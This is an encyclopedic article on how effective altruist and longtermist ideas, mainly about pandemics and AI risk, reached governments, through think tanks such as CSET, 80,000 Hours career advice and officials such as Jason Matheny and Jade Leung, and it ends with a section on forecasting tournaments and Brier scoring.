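# Effective altruist and longtermist ideas in government since 2020

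## Effective altruism, longtermism and what counts as influence on policy

Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with the time and money available. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. Seventeen people setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name two years later. Since about 2020 some of the movement's ideas, chiefly on pandemics and artificial intelligence, have reached ministers, legislators and officials in the United States, Britain, the United Nations and the European Union. By September 2026 the movement was prominent enough for the Pentagon to attack it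 by name, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

The fullest definition is in MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), which describes two projects: working out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the answer. As a first approximation, "good" means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition imposes no duty on anyone, and in a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed including an obligation to make sacrifices. Ordinary members disagree about this. Of 1,843 who answered a 2017 survey, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity, though the respondents selected themselves. MacAskill says he wanted a concept that people of many moral views could use, so his account partly reflects how the leaders would like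 outsiders to see the movement. Even so, membership alone reveals rather little about what a person believes.

Effective altruists usually compare problems before they compare charities. They judge each problem by its scale (how many individuals it affects, and how badly), its neglectedness (how little money and effort already goes to it) and its tractability (how far extra money would help). Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder associated with the movement, uses lead poisoning as an example. About a million deaths a year are attributable to lead, comparable to the toll from malaria or tuberculosis. Before 2024, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem. In Bangladesh, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 per cent after the food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric.

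Problems that other donors ignore score well on the test, which helps to explain how a movement known for mosquito nets came to spend heavily on risks from engineered viruses and AI. The test works less well for these risks, because nobody can measure a fall in the probability of a bioterrorist catastrophe the way researchers can measure lead in blood. For such grants, Coefficient Giving relies more on ranking and qualitative comparison than on formal cost-effectiveness estimates.

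### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the most important moral tasks facing people today. Part of the movement holds it and part does not. MacAskill set out the core of the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on effective altruist lines. With its conclusion added, it runs:

1. Future people matter morally.
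2. There could be enormous numbers of them.
3. People alive now can make a difference to the world those people inhabit.
4. Therefore improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) support the second premise in *The case for strong longtermism* by pointing out that humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth could stay habitable for a billion years. The third premise is the hardest to support, since most of what anyone does today will have no traceable effect on the year 3000. Human extinction this century would be an obvious exception, because it would prevent everything that would have come later, and this is why longtermists so often work on extinction risk.

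In its weak form, longtermism holds that the long-term future is one priority among several. The strong form, according to Thornley's *Summary* of the Greaves and MacAskill paper, holds that the effect of our actions on the far future is the most important thing about them. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he felt very confident of the weak form and was less happy to defend the strong one in public. The difference matters in politics because many ministers could accept the weak form without changing a budget.

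An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The best-known estimates are in Ord's book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020 as Covid-19 was spreading. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He attributed most of it to AI, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

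Some of these estimates rest on more evidence than others. In a 2020 interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord argued that natural risks must be low because *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries of them, which would be next to impossible if the risk were even 1 per cent a century. For AI, which has no such record, he reached his 10 per cent by multiplying two judgements: a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he described his numbers as rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and said that none had changed much, although he thought nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen. Machine learning researchers whom AI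 Impacts surveyed in 2022 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI, half of Ord's figure.

A second term, global catastrophic risk, covers harm on a world scale whether or not it threatens extinction. *Extinction of the human species* notes that writers define it differently. The distinction can change risk estimates greatly. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war will destroy humanity's potential this century at 0.1 per cent, but the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent. A government that cares about its living citizens has good reason to consider the larger figure.

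### The same risks without longtermism

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a government can act on catastrophic risks even if its voters have never heard of longtermism or reject it. They would have cost-benefit analysis guide policy on catastrophes, with longtermism playing only a supplementary part. They reject the strong form of longtermism as a guide. It treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, a premise that many people do not accept. If the loss is that large, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk. No democratic government could keep up the resulting policy and stay in office, because it would have to pay scientists to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and find the money by raising taxes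 on consumption and cutting pensions, medical care and parks.

Their alternative is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. It depends on a figure called the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $118 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the same figure for 2021. The figure for 2025 is $14.2 million.

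Shulman and Thornley apply this to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 of a percentage point. They count as a global catastrophe only an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 of a point:

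330 million people × 0.055% = 181,500 expected American lives

$400 billion ÷ 181,500 ≈ $2.2 million per life

(If the catastrophe killed everyone, the package would save 330,000 lives at about $1.2 million each.) Even $2.2 million per life is less than a fifth of the department's 2021 figure. An agency would also discount later benefits, but they would still exceed the cost. With the lowest value in the department's range, $7 million per life, and a discount rate of 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if future people were given no weight.

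The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe this decade. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that a full defence of this figure would not fit in their chapter. Instead, they imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and ask whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They find that plausible, and think 0.5 of a point is a better estimate. Neither number is based on a trial or historical frequency. On their most cautious inputs, the package is worth its cost only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.06 of a point. With the department's central value and a 3 per cent discount rate, the threshold drops to about 0.025, so the case would just about hold if the 0.1 figure were four times too high, but would fail if it were ten times too high.

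The starting level of risk is also open to doubt. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI (10 per cent), engineered pandemics (3 per cent) and nuclear war (5 per cent) into a risk of at least 17 per cent over the century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. Against that baseline, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is modest, roughly a twentieth of the risk. A sceptic who puts the decade's risk at 0.1 per cent would have to believe that the package removes all of it. The argument therefore still relies on a longtermist's probabilities, although it does not require longtermist ethics.

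Shulman and Thornley give a stronger version of the argument for pandemics in a footnote. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1 per cent a year. Cutting that to 0.8 per cent would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. This still assumes that the measures remove a fifth of the risk, but both the frequency and the damage come from an event that happened. Pandemic measures also make up most of the costings behind the $400 billion. These include $88.2 billion that the Biden administration requested for five years of pandemic preparedness, doubled to cover ten, and a national network to monitor water and sewage for new pathogens, at $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. Work on AI safety and governance comes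 to at most $10 billion. No calculation like the Covid one is available for AI, where the case rests on forecasts.

Some longtermist projects, such as refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund such projects up to the amount that citizens, given their moral commitments, are willing to pay for the sake of the far future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists should not press governments to go beyond what citizens are willing to pay, even in private. Their reasons are partly moral and partly tactical, as the public may shut longtermists out if it suspects them of wanting to impose heavy burdens on the living.

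### Membership, money and agreement

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures remains its main funder and has given away more than $4 billion with its help. The grants have gone to malaria vaccine trials, campaigns to relax zoning laws, and work on farm animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. Many recipients have no particular interest in the far future.

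A person or organization can belong to the movement, take money from its donors, or agree with one of its policies without doing the other two. The best evidence that people belong is their own statement that they do, while grant records show who took money and votes or speeches show agreement. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2017, but the grant did not make OpenAI's staff effective altruists. *Time* found deep ties to the movement among the early staff and funders of the AI company Anthropic, but Scribner reports that neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. A senator who votes to monitor sewage for new pathogens may be motivated by the COVID-19 pandemic rather than by the movement.

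### Five grades of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a junior post in a ministry to a fine on a company, so the table divides it into five grades. The grades are a working scheme for sorting evidence and do not come from the academic literature on lobbying.

| Grade | What has happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | People with ties to the movement work in government or advise it | Staff lists, official biographies, records of who paid for a fellowship |
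| Access | Outsiders have put their case to someone with the power to decide | Meeting logs, lists of witnesses, correspondence |
| Attention to a subject | Officials have taken up a risk that they used to pass over | Dated speeches, strategies, hearings and risk registers, set against earlier ones |
| Wording of a rule | A law, order or standard follows a proposal | A proposal that predates the text, successive drafts, accounts from the drafters |
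| Money or enforcement | The state spends, inspects or punishes | Budgets and actual spending, staff in post, inspections, penalties |

Presence and access are the easiest to document and to overrate. A fellow may spend a year in a Senate office working on something else, and a meeting log rarely records whether the minister was persuaded. Attention matters more, but governments can give it easily. The encouraging signs Ord listed in 2024 include three examples of attention: the UN had begun to treat existential risk as a priority, one British prime minister had quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN, and another had held a summit on the dangers of AI. Ord also mentions the national AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States launched in late 2023, which are stronger evidence because an institute needs staff and a budget.

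Influence on wording is harder to trace. A phrase that appears in a think tank's paper and later in a statute may have come from the paper, or it may have reached both from a company or an older law. Dates can rule out some of these routes, and drafts are more useful. Even a close match is little evidence of practical effect if the rule binds nobody or the legislature never funds the office meant to apply it.

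Ideas do not have to pass through every grade in order. A government could pay for pathogen monitoring after an epidemic without any contact with effective altruists, and a dozen well-placed advisers could have no effect on the law. For the same reason, a high grade does not show that the movement caused the change. Showing that requires some evidence of what officials would have done anyway, and Covid-19 and ChatGPT are powerful rival explanations for changes in the past few years. Ord himself dates the rapid rise in public concern about AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But a shock does not guarantee a policy. Ord says that after Covid-19, spending to prepare for future pandemics was disappointingly weak in Britain and worse in the United States.

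## The first policy centres and the careers of early members

In its first years, effective altruism had little to do with government. Emily Clough accused it in 2015 of a "political blind spot", and Effective Altruism Concepts' *Improving policy* cites her article as an example of one of the main criticisms of the movement, that it paid too little attention to political advocacy. Some members had begun to ask whether policy was worth their time. Niel Bowerman wrote in 2014 about good policy ideas that would not happen yet, and Sebastian Farquhar gave a talk in 2016 called "Should EAs do policy?"

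The policy researchers closest to the movement worked in a few university centres. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied existential risk, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began there. Georgetown University in Washington opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in early 2019. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours encouraged people to go into policy work. Miles Brundage, a research fellow at the Oxford institute, wrote its first detailed guide to AI policy careers and discussed it in 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* argued that technical research on AI safety had grown dramatically, while policy was just as important and now relatively more neglected. By 2019 80,000 Hours had hired Bowerman as its specialist on the subject.

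### The case for government careers

80,000 Hours' *New career review* (2017) announced a guide to the British civil service. The guide opens with a story that shows how much room an official with a specific idea has when a minister has a vague aim and very little time. On the Sunday after Labour's landslide in 1997, Tony Blair phoned Alan Milburn to make him a health minister, and told him that there was no health policy and that his job was to get one. Milburn went to see Graham Winyard, the deputy chief medical officer. Winyard traces the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which helps the National Health Service decide which treatments are cost-effective, to that meeting.

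Few officials get a meeting like that, so the general case for government careers rests on the average budget per official. For Britain, 80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs* divides the whole state budget of £802 billion by the number of civil servants at each level. For the United States, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) does the same with the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year.

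| Group | Number of people | Budget per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK civil servants, all grades | 419,400 | £2 million |
| UK civil servants at graduate-scheme level or above | 145,320 | £6 million |
| UK senior civil service | 5,100 | £157 million |
| US federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 |
| US Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million |
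| US political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million |

80,000 Hours guessed that a talented British official could improve the use of this money by 1 to 10 per cent. For someone at graduate-scheme level, with a starting salary of about £28,000, that would be worth £60,000 to £600,000 a year. One Treasury official said she had in effect decided how £250 million was spent in her area, because ministers were only looking at larger sums.

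A second argument was that people compete less for influence in government than for high salaries. 80,000 Hours was best known at the time for recommending "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate. Competition for such jobs is fierce because everybody wants money. Far fewer people want influence over a government budget badly enough to accept government pay, so 80,000 Hours expected the same amount of influence to be easier to get in government than through donations.

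Under this advice, beginners could expect little influence. They would spend their first years building what 80,000 Hours calls career capital, meaning skills, contacts and a reputation that lead to better jobs later. In Britain they might manage a minister's diary or estimate the economic effects of safety regulations, and in the United States they might take a Defense Department job unrelated to AI. The experience would still be useful if work on AI policy produced no results, because they could move to biosecurity or nuclear risk.

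On a very simple model, the average federal employee in Washington spends 6 per cent of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials. 80,000 Hours thought its readers would do better, particularly graduates of the best law schools, but it had collected no data and was relying on what people in Washington believe. It wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI, which would require some 200 people to enter government if one in ten reached a senior post.

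Jason Matheny made a similar case from inside government in 2017, when he was director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Matheny (2017) told an audience of effective altruists that even fairly junior staff in the White House budget office and on the congressional appropriations committees could affect multi-billion-dollar decisions. He said that a 10 per cent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth a billion dollars in expectation. He also described IARPA's programme managers, who are typically in their thirties and stay for no more than about five years. One of them, the biologist John Julias, had over $50 million to develop ways of telling whether a DNA sequence sent to a synthesis machine is dangerous.

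### Objections to the advice

The budget figures count the same money several times. A political appointee, the senior official below them and the junior official below that cannot all control it, and 80,000 Hours treated its averages as closer to an upper bound. The article also gives the US discretionary budget as $1.2 trillion, but its per-person figures match a budget of about $1.7 trillion. At the lower figure, a political appointee's share is $300 million. This hardly affects the argument, since most of the money in either total is already committed.

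*How high impact are UK policy career paths*, a post on the movement's online forum, counted only the £8.5 billion of British spending it considered open to influence. Divided among about 25,000 policy officials, this is £340,000 each, far below the £2 million average for all civil servants. But only about 200 Treasury officials oversee departments' spending, and the post estimated the influenceable budget of each at £34 million. This is a hundred times the average for policy officials, which suggests that the choice of role within government matters much more than the choice to work there.

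Most of the evidence that individuals make a difference in government comes from their own accounts. For its American article, 80,000 Hours interviewed three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and a number of advisers and researchers. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could name something very beneficial they had done, such as saving the public hundreds of millions of dollars. They said they had more often stopped a harmful policy than started a good one. 80,000 Hours said it had not been able to vet these accounts. People who have done well in government and are willing to talk to a careers charity are also likely to be more pleased with their influence than the average official.

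An entrant's value depends on how they compare with whoever would have taken the job otherwise. The British guide tells readers that they need an "edge", such as specialist knowledge or more attention to the long-term future. On AI, though, 80,000 Hours admitted that it did not know how far concern for the long term would lead to better decisions than those of a typical talented official. The case for ranking the career near the top seems to depend on this question. If the concern makes no difference to decisions, the movement has only supplied governments with capable staff, which is good but hardly enough to justify that ranking.

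The entrant also has to be senior when the important decisions come up, and in the part of government that ends up making them. 80,000 Hours expected the median person on this path to have little social impact, and justified the path by the small chance of a very large impact. It thought a policy job at a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind was usually better than an equally senior job in Washington, because the companies had fewer senior people and their staff could move into government later.

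By 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* still recommended the career but said more about its dangers. It lists a higher risk of doing accidental harm than in most other AI governance work, for example by tying AI safety to one ideological camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. Many of the jobs are partisan, so past donations to one party can disqualify a person while the other holds the White House. The British guide of 2017 treated a graduate scheme as a normal way in, whereas 80,000 Hours now generally advises Americans against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion takes too long. It prefers fellowships, think tanks and election campaigns.

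Forum readers raised a more political objection. In a reply to *Why More EAs Should Work in Government*, one reader argued that government jobs offer the most leverage through actions the job does not reward, such as a congressional staffer slipping crucial language into an obscure bill. Another reader pointed out that officials are expected to be impartial, which limits how openly funders and career groups can promote particular routes. The two replies are in tension. British civil servants must carry out ministers' decisions even when they disagree, and an elected politician might reasonably want to know if an adviser has a separate agenda, however benevolent.

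### The founding of CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch CSET, with Matheny as its head. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019). The grant was large by Open Philanthropy's standards, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

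Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasoning behind the grant. The funder expected demands for government action to become more frequent as AI advanced. A large spending decision or a new regulation could greatly affect the benefits and risks, but in ways that depended on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted policymakers to have well-informed advisers when such decisions arose, and did not ask CSET to promote any particular law. The grant's influence is hard to trace because there was no proposal in 2019 to compare with later rules.

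Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, and agreed with him that people in national security and foreign policy often focus too much on technological superiority. A country with the best technology may still suffer accidents or what Danzig calls emergent effects, which appear in a whole system although no single part of it has them. His example is the First World War. For AI, Open Philanthropy's examples were arms races and first strikes by countries afraid of losing their weapons if they waited. It thought that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse.

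Open Philanthropy also listed its doubts:

- AI's risks were still speculative and poorly understood, so it might be too early to give anyone useful advice.
- By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might bring on regulation before anybody knew how to regulate well. Open Philanthropy thought heavy government involvement might be harmful at that stage.
- Much of the case depended on Matheny. If he left, the funder would have to reconsider its support.
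- New organisations usually run into trouble that nobody has anticipated.

Matheny left CSET after about two years to join the White House in March 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* had recorded another $8 million for the centre that January. In August, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $38.92 million over three years, evidently confident that the centre could manage without him. Dewey Murdick, who had run the centre's data science, was director by then.

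The three grants total $101.92 million. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, put the last grant at $42 million and CSET's funding from all sources at over $100 million, while the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The funder's own records are more reliable. CSET had two smaller backers, the Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities, but it depended overwhelmingly on Open Philanthropy. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the latest one a validation. CSET had published over 120 reports by then, which shows that it was productive but is little evidence of its influence.

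The new centre also hired from outside effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists seven of Matheny's colleagues, at least four of whom had already worked in government. William Hannas had been a China science analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, Jamie Baker had been a judge on the military appeals court, and Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner was the only one of the seven who came from Open Philanthropy.

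Critics on the left have accused this network of encouraging what the funder warned against. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that effective altruist think tanks had ready access to the Biden White House and used it to promote a hawkish line on China, presenting AI as a new arms race. The grant page suggests that the funder intended otherwise, but a funder's intentions do not determine what its grantees recommend. CSET's staff had a good deal of freedom. Murdick said they were free to look for the problems most relevant to Washington, and in 2021 and 2022 much of Washington was worried about China. That freedom also makes it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy dictated CSET's conclusions.

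### Jason Matheny

Matheny has worked in nearly every kind of institution in this history. He studied art history at the University of Chicago and planned to become an architect. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), he came across a World Bank report in the library and learned that about 2.5 million people a year, most of them children, were dying of diseases that vaccines could prevent. In his 2017 talk, Matheny said he also first encountered the argument that some health programmes save far more lives per dollar than others in that report. He went into global health and worked on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV.

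His career changed direction a second time in 2002, when scientists announced that they had assembled a polio virus from scratch. He was working on HIV prevention in India at the time. He and his colleagues feared that somebody would use the same methods to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza, or to make something worse than either. Polio did not worry him much, since vaccines existed. He began working on defences against engineered diseases and wrote to Andrew Marshall, the head of the Pentagon's long-range planning office, without knowing whether he had the right address. Marshall invited him to meet in Washington.

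Matheny also worked on existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to the notice for Matheny (2016), in *Government-driven science and technology*. He said he left research because other people, such as the institute's Nick Bostrom, were better at it, and he thought he could do more by getting them money, which IARPA had. He first worked there on detecting biological weapons, later ran its Office for Anticipating Surprise, which sponsored a large forecasting tournament, and became director of the agency in 2015. He also had a role in policy there. By his account, IARPA led White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology and helped lead the government's strategy for AI research.

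Congress appointed Jason Matheny to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. He moved to CSET in 2019 and then to the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to RAND's profile *Jason Matheny*. In July 2022 he became president of RAND, a large research organisation that works mainly for government. Its trustees chose him from more than 200 candidates.

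He has come close to calling himself an effective altruist. In 2017, while running an intelligence research agency, he told his audience that government was full of low-hanging fruit "that we should be picking as effective altruists", and he ended by asking anyone interested in national security or catastrophic risk to get in touch because he needed the help. RAND's official biography lists Oxford University among his past employers but mentions neither the institute nor the movement, which may only reflect the biography's brevity.

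Matheny's priorities have stayed much the same at RAND. Asked in 2022 what he would like to be remembered for, he said "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater", and added that he hoped it would be greater. He may have meant this lightly, but a reduction of one in 10 billion saves only 0.8 of a life in expectation among the 8 billion people now alive. It would be a major achievement only to someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent. A year later, in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, he quoted the Washington saying that "personnel is policy" and told Schneider that RAND's interviewers sometimes ask candidates about compassion towards future generations, particularly for roles concerned with long-term issues.

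The movement had little to do with Matheny's interests, however. He turned to engineered pandemics seven years before Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Effective altruism gave him an audience of possible recruits and, through Open Philanthropy, the money for a think tank, but he got into the security agencies without its help.

### Other careers in Washington and London

Ben Buchanan followed Matheny from CSET to the White House. Buchanan was a Georgetown academic who had written a book on cybersecurity and international conflict, and he ran CSET's project on AI and cyber operations. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law show that Matheny hired him through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the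 federal government reimbursed the university monthly.

According to Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*, Buchanan served on the National Security Council as director for technology and national security, and as White House special adviser for AI. In the second post he coordinated the administration's work on AI, and he had a large part in the controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He stayed until 2025, and Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* now lists him as an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University. Buchanan is linked to effective altruism through Matheny, who recruited him, and through his work at a centre that the movement's largest funder paid for, but neither link makes him a member.

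Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, nevertheless saw a conflict of interest. In 2024 he wrote to federal agencies that there was reasonable concern that borrowed AI specialists were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Cruz named Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House. Anthropic later supported the chip controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Donald Trump had used the same act to hire AI experts.

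The documents do not show Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy giving Buchanan instructions, and taxpayers covered his pay through the reimbursements. The *Examiner* acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Cruz's complaint still has some merit, because an administration short of AI specialists will borrow them from wherever they work, and in 2021 one of those workplaces was a two-year-old institution that owed its existence to a single donor.

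Toner has closer ties to that donor. She was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of GovAI, before joining CSET as director of strategy. Soon afterwards, 80,000 Hours interviewed her on its podcast as one of the people who helped found the centre. Her move to CSET did not put her in government, and her influence, like that of most think tank researchers, depends on whether officials choose to listen.

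In April 2024 the Commerce Department announced that Paul Christiano would be head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. He had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. His work is connected to longtermism mainly by its subject, since the danger that Ord and many other longtermists rank highest is that advanced AI will escape human control.

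The clearest British case is Jade Leung. She helped found GovAI at the Future of Humanity Institute and was GovAI's head of research and partnerships (GovAI, *Jade Leung*). She then led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute. In August 2025, Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She succeeded Matt Clifford and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. 80,000 Hours had recommended this order of working at a company first and in government afterwards.

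Leung's views are also on record. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which GovAI lists among her publications, calls on society to manage the risks of highly capable models proactively. Her job as adviser is broader than managing those risks. The official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, mentions both preparing for transformative AI and unlocking its benefits, and it connects the post to the government's plans for economic growth.

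### Ages and career plans

A student who discovered effective altruism at 22 in 2012 is 36 in 2026, and a founding member of Giving What We Can who was 22 in 2009 is 39. People begin to get senior jobs at these ages, so one would expect more early members in high office in the 2020s than in the 2010s even if the movement had stopped recruiting.

Ordinary promotion is still too slow to explain the careers above. 80,000 Hours estimated that a British civil servant needs about 15 years to reach the lowest rank of the senior civil service. A graduate who joined in 2012 would reach it in about 2027, and one who read the 80,000 Hours guide in October 2017 and joined the following year would reach it in about 2033. Buchanan, Christiano and Leung were already specialists when they joined from outside, at a time when governments suddenly wanted people who understood AI. Matheny rose within an agency,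 but he started much earlier.

Surveys suggest that only a minority of effective altruists have chosen government. In the 2019 survey, run by Rethink Charity, 118 of the 1,206 people who answered a question about their experience (9.8 per cent) had at least three years of work or graduate study in government and policy, compared with 27.2 per cent in software engineering. On a separate question about career plans, which received 1,877 answers, 37.8 per cent expected to earn to give and 36.6 per cent hoped to work for an effective altruist organisation. But when 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism asked the movement's leaders which talents it would need over the next five years, government and policy came first, with 12.9 per cent of all responses.

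In *EA Survey 2022*, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents gave government and policy as their main strategy for having an impact, while 20.6 per cent chose research and 19.6 per cent were still deciding. A reader's comment under *Why More EAs Should Work in Government* puts the share in a later survey at about 10 per cent. These figures do not establish a trend, because the 2019 question asked about experience and the later ones asked about plans. The respondents were also self-selected. Leaders continued to report a need for people with policy skills. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* again lists government and policy expertise among the skills that stood out, although the organisers chose that year's participants with particular attention to branding and funding decisions.

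The absolute numbers are small. If one in ten of the 118 people with policy experience in 2019 went on to a senior post, the rate 80,000 Hours assumed, there would be about 12 senior officials across every country in the survey. The true figure could be much higher, since many members never fill in the survey. The forum post claims that for every effective altruist in a government department there are a dozen in universities, nonprofits or think tanks, but it offers no data. A careers adviser replied that more members work in government than the community realises.

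## Forecasting tournaments and platforms used by governments

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Jason Matheny directed before he opened CSET, paid for a test of whether people can learn to predict world politics. Intelligence reports usually express doubt in words, which are hard to mark right or wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10 per cent or as high as 90. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write a question with a deadline and a clear test of the answer, participants give a numerical probability and change it as news comes in, and the organisers score everyone once the outcome is known.

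### Scoring and combining forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always gets 0.25. Squaring the error makes the penalty for confident mistakes large, and it also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 80 per cent and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they say 100 per cent to look decisive, or 60 per cent to look cautious, they can expect 0.20.

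The average of several people's forecasts is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Suppose three forecasters each answer two questions, one about event A, which happens, and one about event B, which does not.

| Forecaster | Event A (happens) | Event B (does not happen) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 60% | 0.185 |
| Ben | 40% | 10% | 0.185 |
| Carla | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |
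| Average of the three | 70% | 30% | 0.09 |

Anna leans too far towards "yes" and Ben too far towards "no", so their errors partly cancel. Only Carla beats the average, and nobody could have known beforehand that she would. On any question, the score of the average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, which here is 0.137 − 0.047 = 0.09. So the average forecast never scores worse than the members do on average. Averaging helps most when people disagree, and doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

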